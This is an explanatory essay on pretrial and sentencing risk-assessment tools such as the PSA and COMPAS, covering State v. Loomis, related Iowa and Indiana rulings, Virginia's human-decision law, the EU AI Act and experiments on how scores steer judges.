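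Everyone starts with 25 points and can lose points on each of eight factors, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026). The score drops by 6 points for a bench warrant in the past year, 5 for having no address, and 3 each for a pending case and for having no phone number. The remaining deductions are for repeated warrants and recent convictions. Someone with the worst answer to every question scores 0.

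The agency has matched each band of scores with the share of people who attended every required hearing in past cases.

| Score | Attend every hearing, out of 100 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96 | Release on recognizance |
| 23–24 | 93 | Release on recognizance |
| 21–22 | 89 | Release on recognizance |
| 19–20 | 83 | Release on recognizance |
| 16–18 | 72 | Release on recognizance, except for violent felonies: "consider all options" |
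| 12–15 | 62 | Release on recognizance for misdemeanours; "consider all options" for felonies |
| 9–11 | 48 | Release on recognizance not recommended |
| 7–8 | 42 | Release on recognizance not recommended |
| 4–6 | 33 | Release on recognizance not recommended |
| 0–3 | 30 | Release on recognizance not recommended |

Suppose the invented defendant had built up the same record in New York State, had a phone, and had spent a combined two years at his last two addresses. He would lose 4 points for a warrant between one and two years old, 1 for the misdemeanour, 1 for the felony and 2 for the short time at his addresses. That leaves him with 17 points. Because theft is not a violent felony, the recommendation would be release on recognizance, without the meetings that New Jersey or New Orleans would recommend.

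A person with no criminal record, no address and no phone would also score 17, though the PSA would give that person the lowest possible failure-to-appear score. New York's designers included these facts because they were among the factors that best predicted attendance in an analysis of 1.6 million cases. As a result, homelessness can count against a defendant almost as much as a recent warrant.

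The recommendation also depends on the charge. For someone with 17 points, a violent felony charge changes the recommendation to "consider all options", which covers release on recognizance, supervised release and bail. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) note in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that the evidence on attendance would suggest the reverse, because people accused of violent felonies in New York are more likely than others to return to court, even after adjusting for other factors. They write that the stricter cut-off builds in an assumption that judges will want more certainty before releasing someone on such a charge.

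That may be a realistic view of judges, who might not have trusted a tool that ignored it. But harsher recommendations for a group that returns to court more often are hard to justify as a forecast.

### What the judge sees

According to Imai and colleagues, a PSA report lists the scores, the answers to the nine factors, the past events behind those answers and the framework's recommendation. New York's form lists each deduction and highlights the defendant's score, the matching attendance rate and the recommendation. Judges have little time to study these details. Greiner and colleagues report that a first appearance in Dane County typically lasted three to seven minutes, and that the lawyers usually got the printout only minutes before the session began.

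Under that pressure, a recommendation has some advantages over a score. A court can adopt "release with monitoring" as an order, but a 4 out of 6 doesn't indicate what to do, or even how many people with that score miss court. A recommendation also gives the lawyers something to argue against. In Dane County, when a prosecutor wanted something different, the commissioner would ask why.

A recommended level of supervision can take effect without a commissioner choosing it. Commissioners in Dane County rarely if ever specified how closely the pretrial office should supervise someone. If a commissioner referred a defendant for supervision without naming a level, and the case had a PSA report, the office automatically applied the level recommended in the framework's local table.

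Commissioner Jason Hanson, who conducted most of the hearings during the county's trial of the PSA, told the researchers that he looked first at the failure-to-appear score and the missed hearings behind it, especially those in the past two years. He then considered any pending case, followed by the new-arrest score. He gave less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence and suspected that it came out of a debate about community standards. Judge Nicholas McNamara, who consulted the printouts when he reviewed bail later in a case, also gave the recommendation little weight.

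People are not always good at explaining their own decisions, and two officials are a small sample. Still, Hanson's suspicion was largely correct, since officials do choose what goes in each box. Goh and colleagues found that New York judges released fewer people as scores fell, even among defendants with the same recommendation, so the recommendation may not be all that counts. Those judges may have been responding to the score itself or to the warrants and convictions that lowered it.

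### Changing the risk with a reminder

If many people miss court because they forget, a court can lower the risk cheaply by reminding them. New Jersey sends automated reminders to every released defendant, including those on recognizance. New Orleans plans to send a text message 48 hours before each hearing. The *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* of Davis County, Utah, provides for a notice at least two days ahead, with extra reminders or other help for people at the highest levels.

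According to the publisher's guide, research shows that letters, phone calls and text messages can improve appearance rates by about 30 to 50%. The range makes more sense as a reduction in missed appearances, because appearance rates in most courts are too high to rise by that much. If 80% of defendants already appear, a 30% improvement would bring the rate to 104%. In the imaginary county where 20 of 100 defendants missed a hearing, reminders would then reduce that number to between 10 and 14. This is still a rough estimate, because it pools several kinds of reminder and the effect presumably depends on whether the court has a working phone number or address.

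According to the same guide, however, studies with adequate methods have not shown that making people pay before release improves court attendance.

Reminders also affect what a score means. Researchers finished developing the PSA in 2013, and Dane County began offering text reminders to all released defendants in 2017. If the reminders worked, people there with a score of 4 would have missed fewer hearings than people with the same score did before. The score could still rank defendants correctly, with people who score 4 missing court more often than people who score 2. But a county that set its supervision levels before it introduced reminders may be supervising people who now need only a text message.

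## The view that a score is lawful advice if the judge decides

Judges were predicting risk long before risk scores existed. They grant probation when they expect a defendant to mostly stay out of trouble, and they set bail according to what they think will bring the defendant back to court. Most courts and legislatures have adopted the view that a risk score is one more piece of evidence for these predictions. The judge can reject the score and must give reasons for the decision, and an appeals court may review those reasons.

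Supporters also point out that the alternative to a score is often a hunch. In *Gallion*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court warned against conclusions about human nature that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment". It returned to that warning in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing. The court noted that the American Bar Association had urged states to adopt risk assessment tools, partly because low-risk people may become more likely to reoffend when locked up with high-risk people. If so, a tool that identifies low-risk defendants could spare some of them prison and reduce crime.

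*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by the COMPAS vendor Equivant, similarly presents the tool as an aid to judges and emphasizes that its scores did not determine the outcome for Loomis.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them when choosing a sentence within the maximum for the offences the defendant admits.

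COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its risk scales. The presentence report that contained the scores warned that they "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison. But the prosecutor told the judge that the high scores were factors in determining the right sentence.

Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools. He gave Loomis two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five years of supervision in the community. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

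Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that judges who used the scores ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous a defendant was. He said the judges did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused the request and said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the report had never mentioned COMPAS. The state Court of Appeals then passed the constitutional question to the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

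### Secrecy, group data and gender

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He objected that the formula was secret, relied on data about other people and used gender.

Loomis based his argument about secrecy on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw. Loomis said he was in a similar position because Northpointe would not disclose how it calculated the scores. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, who wrote the majority opinion, called the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 past arrests, and he could challenge any answers that were wrong.

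This answers only part of the objection, because Loomis still could not find out how much any answer had added to his score. Relying on Northpointe's guide, the court accepted that the scores drew largely on criminal history. The later work on age by Rudin and her colleagues suggests that this description was at best incomplete.

The evidence on the tool's accuracy was mixed. A New York study had found the recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same agency found that the general recidivism scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not yet completed its own validation study. The justices said they were in no position to evaluate the science and instead required warnings about it.

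Loomis argued that a defendant has a right to an individual sentence, whereas a COMPAS score is based on how similar people have behaved. The court agreed that making a score the determinative factor in a sentence would raise due process problems. But it held that a score considered with other evidence gives the judge a more complete picture of the defendant. It expected judges to use discretion in weighing the score, as corrections staff do when they override a computed risk level.

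I think this reply is stronger than it first appears, because the other evidence is partly about groups too.

A judge who thinks a defendant with 12 arrests is likely to be arrested again is also generalizing from other people with long records. COMPAS does this more systematically, though a number on a chart can be easier to mistake for a measurement of the defendant himself.

Neither side could say exactly how COMPAS used gender. The State said the department gave men and women the same assessment and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. Loomis argued that the formula treated gender as a risk factor. The court accepted the use of gender because men reoffend more often than women, and a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both. The court also said Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender.

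The accuracy argument makes sense if the formula uses gender to predict crime, but it doesn't fit the State's account, in which raw scores are ranked within each gender. If a man and a woman give identical answers and have the same raw score, but women's raw scores tend to be lower, she will rank higher among women than he does among men. She will get the higher decile score, even though she is probably less likely to reoffend. The department's 2016 memo on norm groups supports the State's account. If gender affected the score only through this ranking, its use probably helped Loomis.

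Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, the usual constitutional ground for challenging rules that treat men and women differently. The Wisconsin justices noted this, so their ruling does not settle whether such a claim would succeed. Loomis did cite an equal protection case, *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Court did so even though Oklahoma defended the law with statistics about young men's drinking.

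### What judges in Wisconsin may do with a score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and set out rules for later cases.

| Purpose | May the judge use a COMPAS score? |
|---|---|
| Diverting a low-risk defendant from prison to an alternative | Yes, as one factor |
| Assessing whether the defendant would be safe under supervision in the community | Yes, but the score cannot be the determinative factor |
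| Setting conditions such as drug tests or electronic monitoring | Yes, as one factor |
| Determining whether the defendant goes to prison | No |
| Determining how severe the sentence is | No |

These purposes are hard to keep apart. A judge who uses a low score to divert someone from prison is using it to help decide whether that person goes there. A judge who decides, partly because of a high score, that supervision would be unsafe has usually also chosen prison. The rules would be more consistent if judges could use a score to keep a defendant out of prison but not to help send one there. The court did not adopt that reading, and it upheld the sentence of a judge who had listed the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation.

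Judges must also explain which other factors "independently support" the sentence. And any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list the limits on its use, together with these cautions:

- Northpointe has treated the formula as proprietary and has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
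- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The caution about a national sample was partly out of date when the court issued it, because the Department of Corrections had switched to Wisconsin norm groups about six months earlier. However, ranking people against a local group does not test whether the predictions come true. The court said the cautions would need regular updates. Critics doubt that written warnings change what judges do.

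No justice dissented, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that readers would think the majority allowed more than it intended. She wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. She cited dictionary definitions of "consider" as to weigh something and "rely" as to depend on it.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. She also called her court's poor understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief on the subject.

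The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017, according to a citation in the Iowa Supreme Court's *State v. Guise* (2018). That refusal does not endorse the ruling, which binds only Wisconsin courts.

### Indiana and Iowa

The Wisconsin justices drew on the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), which concerned the LSI-R and similar tools. The Indiana court unanimously held that judges could use the scores to tailor a penalty to the defendant, but not as aggravating or mitigating factors in setting its length, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used*. Aggravating and mitigating factors are facts that count for a harsher or more lenient sentence. A score could still help the judge decide "the manner in which a sentence is to be served", a phrase *Loomis* later quoted.

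The Indiana rule applies to low scores as well as high ones. In a companion case, a defendant convicted of child molesting argued that the trial judge should have treated a relatively low LSI-R score as mitigating. The justices answered by citing *Malenchik*, as an extract in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) shows. Wisconsin's rule is more favorable to low-risk defendants, at least on paper, because it expressly lets judges use a score to divert them from prison.

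The Iowa Supreme Court could have decided the constitutional question in three cases on a single day in December 2018, but did not reach it in any of them. The lead case was *State v. Gordon* (2018). Sean Gordon had pleaded guilty to sexually abusing a 14-year-old girl. One tool rated his risk of reoffending as average and another as high. His lawyer told the sentencing judge that the defence did not object to the use of the report, apart from a recommendation about custody, and the judge imposed a prison term of up to ten years.

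Gordon argued for the first time on appeal that the tools violated due process. The justices said they could not judge tools they knew nothing about. A defendant who wants to make this argument must object at sentencing and bring evidence about the tool. Gordon could still claim in a separate case that his lawyer had been ineffective. The Iowa Supreme Court (2018) reached the same result in *State v. Buesing*.

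The remaining case, *Guise*, shows how much a missing objection can matter. Montez Guise kicked down his ex-girlfriend's apartment door and pleaded guilty to burglary. Under the plea agreement, prosecutors recommended probation with a suspended ten-year prison sentence, but Guise violated his release conditions before the hearing. The presentence report had one sentence on the Iowa Risk Revised, which indicated that he "should be supervised at an intensive level". The report gave no score and no information about the tool's accuracy.

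At the hearing, the judge told Guise that his risk level called for intensive supervision and added, "for that reason, I'm not accepting the plea agreement". The judge then sent him to prison for up to ten years. The judge had apparently treated a recommendation about supervision as a reason for prison, which is close to what *Loomis* forbids. But Guise's lawyer had not objected, so the Iowa Supreme Court did not decide whether the judge had acted lawfully. Justia, a legal website, wrongly states in its summary of the opinion that the justices found no due process violation.

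Justice Appel agreed with the result but wrote separately about the danger of presenting a conclusion without its statistical context. He compared risk scores to the FBI's discredited method of matching bullets to a particular box, which experts had often presented in court without explaining how little a match meant. Iowa courts treat admitting evidence of a DNA match without the probability of a random match as an error. By that standard, the single sentence about Guise's risk would have been plainly inadequate.

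Appel also suggested why a competent lawyer might not object. Guise had a favourable plea agreement and the report mentioned the tool only in passing, so his lawyer may have concluded that "the less said the better". An objection can draw the judge's attention to the score, but a defendant whose lawyer doesn't object loses the argument on appeal.

Lower courts in Iowa have since become more comfortable with the tools. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) held that state law allows risk assessments as "pertinent information" at sentencing. Four years later, Ryan Allen complained that his assessment counted his unemployment before prison, although he now had a job there. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld his sentence and found that he had preserved only one of his four arguments for review.

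### Laws that reserve the decision to a person

Some legislatures require judges to consider risk assessments. *Loomis* lists several such laws, including Kentucky's, which applies at sentencing, and Washington State's, which applies at sentencing when risk reports are available. As the opinion describes them, neither law obliges the judge to agree with the result. For pretrial decisions, Kentucky has gone further by tying a presumption of release to the score.

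Virginia addressed the question with a law about who must decide. Cliff Hayes, the state delegate who introduced it, said it aimed to prevent over-reliance on AI tools and that "human judgement must remain central", according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025).

Hayes's original text, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), required a qualified person to review a tool's recommendation before anyone used it in a decision about pretrial release, sentencing, probation or parole. That person also had to record the recommendation and the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it.

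Legislators dropped the record-keeping duty. The version they sent to the governor, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), required the judge or other responsible official to make the decision and barred them from basing it "solely" on a tool's recommendation. The governor returned the bill with recommended changes, and it then passed unanimously, according to The JCR (2025), a magazine for court reporters. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), took effect on July 1, 2025. It still gives the decision to the judge, but replaces the ban on relying "solely" on a tool with a ban on deciding "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

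A judge who adopted every recommendation without reading anything else in the file would have broken the original bill by giving no reasons, and the second version by relying on the tool alone. Under the final law, the judge could answer that a human was involved. A defence lawyer might reply that the law also requires the judge to have "made" the decision, and that someone who signs whatever the software produces has not done so, but the dropped wording would have made this much easier to argue. The law also makes the use of a recommendation open to "any challenge or objection permitted by law", which seems to preserve existing objections without creating a new one.

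The law's definition of an AI-based tool covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates predictions or recommendations. This definition is broad enough to include COMPAS, and probably the PSA.

The European Union puts more of the duty on the companies that make the tools. Its AI Act classes certain systems as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance includes those that criminal courts use to estimate the likelihood of recidivism. Under the Commission's *Article 14* text, a provider must supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the system's output, and disregard or override that output.

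These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026. It is unclear whether a simple table of points, such as the PSA's, would count as an AI system under the Act.

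Even when the rule applies, it will be hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a manual mentions automation bias more easily than whether a judge kept it in mind. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act's focus on providers because over-reliance can come from both a system's design and the setting in which it is used. A provider has little control over parts of that setting, such as how many minutes a court allows for each hearing.

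### What the judge has to do

A judge's freedom to disagree with a score is a minimal test of authority, because a judge can have that freedom and never use it, or use it badly. The judge in *Samsa* was free to reject the low risk rating and did, but partly because he misread the needs scales as signs of danger.

The majority in *Loomis* wants the judge to know the tool's limits and have other reasons for the sentence, as well as being free to decide. Abrahamson would also have the judge explain why the tool deserves weight in the case at hand. This would take time, but it would be most useful in a case like *Samsa*, where a judge who had to explain the needs scales might have noticed the mistake, or at least stated it clearly enough for an appeal court to correct.

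The majority's demand for independent reasons is hard to apply because a risk score is based on much of the same information as those reasons. Horne cited Loomis's history and his failures under supervision, and later said that the high scores had "reinforced" his assessment. But COMPAS had used arrests and supervision failures to calculate those scores, so their agreement with Loomis's record only weakly confirmed Horne's assessment.

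Independent reasons can also support sentences of different lengths. Suppose the facts of a case would justify either five or six years in prison, and a high score leads the judge to choose six. *Loomis* forbids this because the score has made the sentence more severe. But the judge can truthfully list other factors that support six years, so the stated reasons would not reveal that the score added a year.

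Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it has the same problem. A judge who weighs a score will sometimes impose a different sentence because of it, and in those cases the sentence depends on the score. There is little point in giving judges a score that can never change the sentence.

### Proving that a score decided a case

A Wisconsin defendant who says a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Appeal courts also start from a strong presumption that the sentence was reasonable. The main evidence is usually the transcript of the hearing, in which the judge may mention a score in a long list of reasons.

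Loomis had better evidence than most defendants that the score affected his sentence, because Horne had mentioned COMPAS by name and given the risk tools as one of his reasons for refusing probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still concluded that Horne had "essentially" given the assessment little or no weight. It relied in part on what Horne said after Loomis had challenged the sentence.

Horne may have been right that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Loomis had a long record, and Horne believed the prosecutors' account of the shooting. But a judge who has seen a score cannot go back and decide the case without it, and has a reason to defend the original sentence. Loomis's lawyer argued that considering COMPAS at all was an error. He did not try to show that the other factors were insufficient, and he conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence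 if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

Randomised trials can show that scores change decisions, but they are little help to an individual defendant. No defendant in the Dane County trial could use its result to prove that the PSA had changed the decision in their own case.

A written explanation at the time of the decision, as Hayes's original bill required, would give appeal courts better evidence than a judge's recollection months later. The courts would identify a judge who openly treats a supervision level as a reason for prison, as the judge in *Guise* appeared to do, but would be much less likely to identify one who sincerely believes the score made no difference.

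## The view that scores steer judges and should be kept out

Critics argue that a risk score in the file shifts a judge's thinking whether or not the judge means to rely on it, so a judge who sincerely says the score made no difference may be wrong. If the critics are right, telling judges to "consider" a score cautiously won't work, and courts should keep it away from them. Many critics would object even if judges ignored the scores, because they think it is unfair to use a score to decide a person's liberty.

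### How a number could steer a judge

Anchoring is the tendency to pull an estimate towards a figure one has just seen, even if that figure is poor evidence. Legal training doesn't seem to prevent it. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, legal professionals rolled a pair of rigged dice and then sentenced an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave five months on average, and those who rolled a high number gave eight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list this among several experiments that found anchoring in jurors and judges.

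A risk score is better evidence than a roll of dice, so a judge who moves towards it may be right to do so. Critics worry that judges will move too far, or move without noticing. In an online experiment with real Broward County cases, researchers showed one group of participants COMPAS scores that had been lowered by three points and another group scores that had been raised by three. The participants' own risk ratings averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second, so they followed the false scores part of the way. But they rated defendants on much the same scale as the score, which makes it easy to copy, while a judge has to turn a risk into a prison term or a bail amount.

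The EU's AI Act warns about automation bias, which is over-reliance on machines. According to Green and Chen (2019) in *Disparate Interactions*, this bias leads people to miss a system's errors and to follow the system without considering contrary information. A judge might not notice that an arrest on the form belongs to someone else, or might read about a defendant's ten sober years and still defer to a high score.

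There is little evidence that judges over-rely on risk scores. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group writes in *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* that judges often do so when pressed for time, but it names no studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance in the research they reviewed.

A score can also make a contestable guess look like a scientific finding. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* warns of an "undeserved imprimatur of impartiality". It is harder for a defence lawyer to challenge a score of 9 out of 10 than a judge's impression that a man is dangerous.

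Judges also have reason to fear blame if a defendant they release commits a serious crime. They may face bad headlines or lose an election, while few people hear about a jailed defendant who would have caused no trouble. A high score makes release harder to defend and gives the judge a justification for detention. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and found that they cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

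That finding only partly supports the critics. A judge who cites a score only when it suits them has probably already decided, so the score isn't anchoring the decision. The score could still matter if the judge would have hesitated to set high bail without a number to cite.

Low scores may give judges less protection from blame. Esthappan cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges departed from scores toward harsher decisions more often after events such as the arrest of a released local defendant for a violent crime.

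### Paul Zilly's extra six months

In February 2013, Paul Zilly appeared for sentencing in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. According to Angwin and colleagues, the prosecutor asked for one year in county jail, followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed to a plea deal. COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for general recidivism. Judge James Babler said the risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

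A public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he hadn't designed the software for sentencing and didn't like the idea of a decision based on COMPAS alone. In November 2013, Babler cut the prison term to 18 months. He said that without COMPAS he would likely have given "one year, six months" in the first place.

Babler put a figure on the score's effect, which judges rarely do. His account is also more persuasive than Judge Horne's assurance that COMPAS made no difference to Loomis's sentence, because Babler was conceding a problem with his own decision. But by that account, he would probably have exceeded the prosecutor's recommendation without COMPAS. The original prison term was twelve months longer than the recommended jail term, and COMPAS explains about six of those months.

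Babler also seems to have misread the report, since a medium rating for general recidivism is not as bad as it could be.

Angwin and colleagues also interviewed John Hurley, a judge who oversaw most pretrial release hearings in Broward County. He said COMPAS had helped when he was new but that he hadn't relied on it "in a couple years". He had set bonds of $1,000 each for two teenage girls who took a child's bike and scooter, although the recommended amount was $0. COMPAS had rated one high risk and the other medium. Hurley couldn't remember whether the scores had influenced him.

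Across the county, people with higher scores stayed in jail slightly longer before trial. The reporters acknowledge that this may be because people with high scores were less able to pay bail.

### Why written cautions may not help

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court responded to these dangers by attaching written cautions to every COMPAS report. A Harvard Law Review comment on the case argues that the cautions won't change how judges use the scores. The caution about race mentions that studies "have raised questions", but it doesn't name the studies or give the size of any disparity. A judge can't tell from this whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it.

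Most judges can't work out how much to discount the scores, because the formula is secret and few of them are likely to understand such tools any better than the Wisconsin justices did. State laws and the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model laws that endorses the scores, also put pressure on judges to use them.

In another online experiment with Broward cases, researchers showed some participants COMPAS scores with the *Loomis* caution about race. Those participants predicted reoffending correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for people who saw the scores without the caution. The difference could easily be due to chance. This is weak support for the critics, because a caution might lead people to trust a score less without improving their predictions.

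The Harvard comment recommends excluding tools with secret methods, or limiting their use until researchers have studied them further. Better cautions could also address some of its criticisms. A court could tell judges how often people with a given score reoffended locally, and how often the tool wrongly rated people as high risk.

### Laboratory tests with lay people

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked 103 people to predict whether each of 50 Broward defendants would commit a new crime within two years. After answering, participants saw a computer prediction that they knew to be right 68% of the time, and could then change their answer. They changed it in 390 of 5,150 cases (7.6%), and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

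The 7.6% figure understates the advice's influence because it includes 3,692 cases in which participants had already given the same answer as the computer. In the other 1,458 cases, they disagreed with the computer, and they switched to its answer in 340 of them (23%).

Most of the changes were towards leniency, with 260 towards predicting no new crime and 130 towards predicting one. The researchers concluded that lenient advice had a stronger effect, but their counts suggest that most changes were lenient because participants started out harsher than the computer. Participants predicted a new crime in 48% of cases, and the computer did so in 32%. Advice reduced the number of disagreements by 18% where the computer was more lenient than the participant, and by 26% where it was harsher. A score can therefore steer people towards release if they would otherwise be more pessimistic than the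 tool.

Green and Chen found a much larger effect. They recruited 554 people online to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants saw a risk score and others did not. For each defendant, the researchers calculated:

Influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

If people estimate a 40% risk on their own, and people who see a score of 60% estimate 52%, the score has moved the estimate 12 points across a 20-point gap, so its influence is 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

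One likely reason the two experiments' results differ is that Green and Chen's participants saw the score before answering, whereas the others committed to an answer first. Participants who give percentages can also make small adjustments that a yes-or-no answer would hide. Judges usually see the score before they decide, which is closer to Green and Chen's design.

The score helped participants, though they used it imperfectly. Among defendants who neither missed court nor got arrested, participants without the score wrongly rated 17.7% as likely to do one or the other. The rate fell to 14.8% with the score, but it was 10.1% for the algorithm alone. Participants also couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm was, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. This is a problem for the view that judges will know when to disregard a score. But participants could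 tell fairly well how much the score had influenced them, which gives some reason to believe accounts like Babler's.

When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was also greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). But seeing the score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that could be due to chance.

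### An experiment with 340 judges

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, tested judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read about a man convicted of a drug offence and chose probation, jail or prison. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was relatively poor or affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information, which was the same in either case. The table gives the probability of jail or prison, as quoted in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

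| Information in the file | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The researchers think poverty affects a judge's view of a defendant in two ways. A judge may blame a labourer who dropped out of high school less than a computer technician with a degree, because the labourer had fewer chances. The judge may also expect the labourer to offend again. Risk information may have turned the judges' attention from blame to risk, so that poverty counted against the defendant.

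If the groups were about the same size, the overall incarceration rate was about 53% with or without the risk assessment. A study that measured only that rate would have found no effect, even though the assessment changed who went to jail. Small average effects in real courts could hide similar changes.

### From the experiment to the courtroom

Experiments on laypeople are weak evidence about judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that the participants are not experts and make predictions rather than decisions. They earn a few dollars, nobody goes to jail because of their answers, and no voter will hold them responsible. They also read a tidy profile, while a judge has police reports, lawyers' arguments and a defendant in the room.

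These differences could make the effect of scores look either too large or too small. A judge with more information might give the score less weight, but one who has three minutes per case and fears bad publicity might give it more.

Using real judges solves the problem of expertise, but the case is still imaginary. Skeem and her co-authors deliberately chose a case that could reasonably lead to either probation or incarceration, where a score is most able to affect the sentence. They warn that their experiment may overestimate the effect and that the result may not apply to other offences or to low-risk defendants.

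### Objections that don't depend on steering

Some critics object to judging people by the groups they belong to. The law professor Megan Stevenson told The Intercept in 2020 that a court acting on risk alone would "lock up all the teenagers and young adults" and release them at 30. People don't choose their age, and few choose to be poor. The legal scholar Sonja Starr, quoted in the Harvard comment, calls using such factors "overt discrimination based on demographics and socioeconomic status".

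Even in a high-risk group, most people won't do what the court fears. The Intercept reported that 99% of the defendants in Cook County, Illinois, whom the PSA rated high risk and judges released faced no new violent crime charge. Judges may have released the safest high-risk defendants, so the figure could be lower for the whole group. But it would have to be far lower for jailing all of them to seem a reasonable way to prevent violence.

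Defenders reply that judges generalize from groups with or without a score, and that leaving out the contested facts makes scores less accurate. Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that this happens when a tool omits items linked to race, such as poverty and joblessness. This reply is stronger at the bail stage, where the law calls for a prediction, than at sentencing. If two men commit the same burglary together, the younger one doesn't deserve a longer sentence because men his age reoffend more often. Defenders can accept this and still use scores to choose treatment or probation conditions, as the California judge Mark Boessenecker recommends.

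Secrecy is easier to fix. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told the same reporters that courts should not allow risk assessments unless both sides can see all the data behind them. The PSA's publisher already discloses its factors and weights, so this objection applies only to secret formulas. Defenders can add that judges who rely on intuition don't disclose how they weigh each factor either. But some courts don't give the score to the defendant's lawyer or read it aloud, according to The Intercept, and publishing the formula does little to help defendants who never learn their scores.

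The objection about policing is harder to answer. "Arrest is something the state does to you," the law professor Sandra Mayson told The Intercept. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods 40 of every 100 people commit a crime, and police arrest half the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates will be 20% and 10%. A tool built on those arrests would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and it would appear accurate in a study that checked its predictions against later arrests.

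Defenders of risk scores often respond with validation studies. A table from a pretrial services association, NAPSA (2024), lists 17 such studies, of which 12 found no racial bias or disparity. Three found some, one found it for missed court dates but not for arrests, and one didn't examine race. These results are useful, but a study that measures reoffending by arrests can't detect bias in the arrests themselves.

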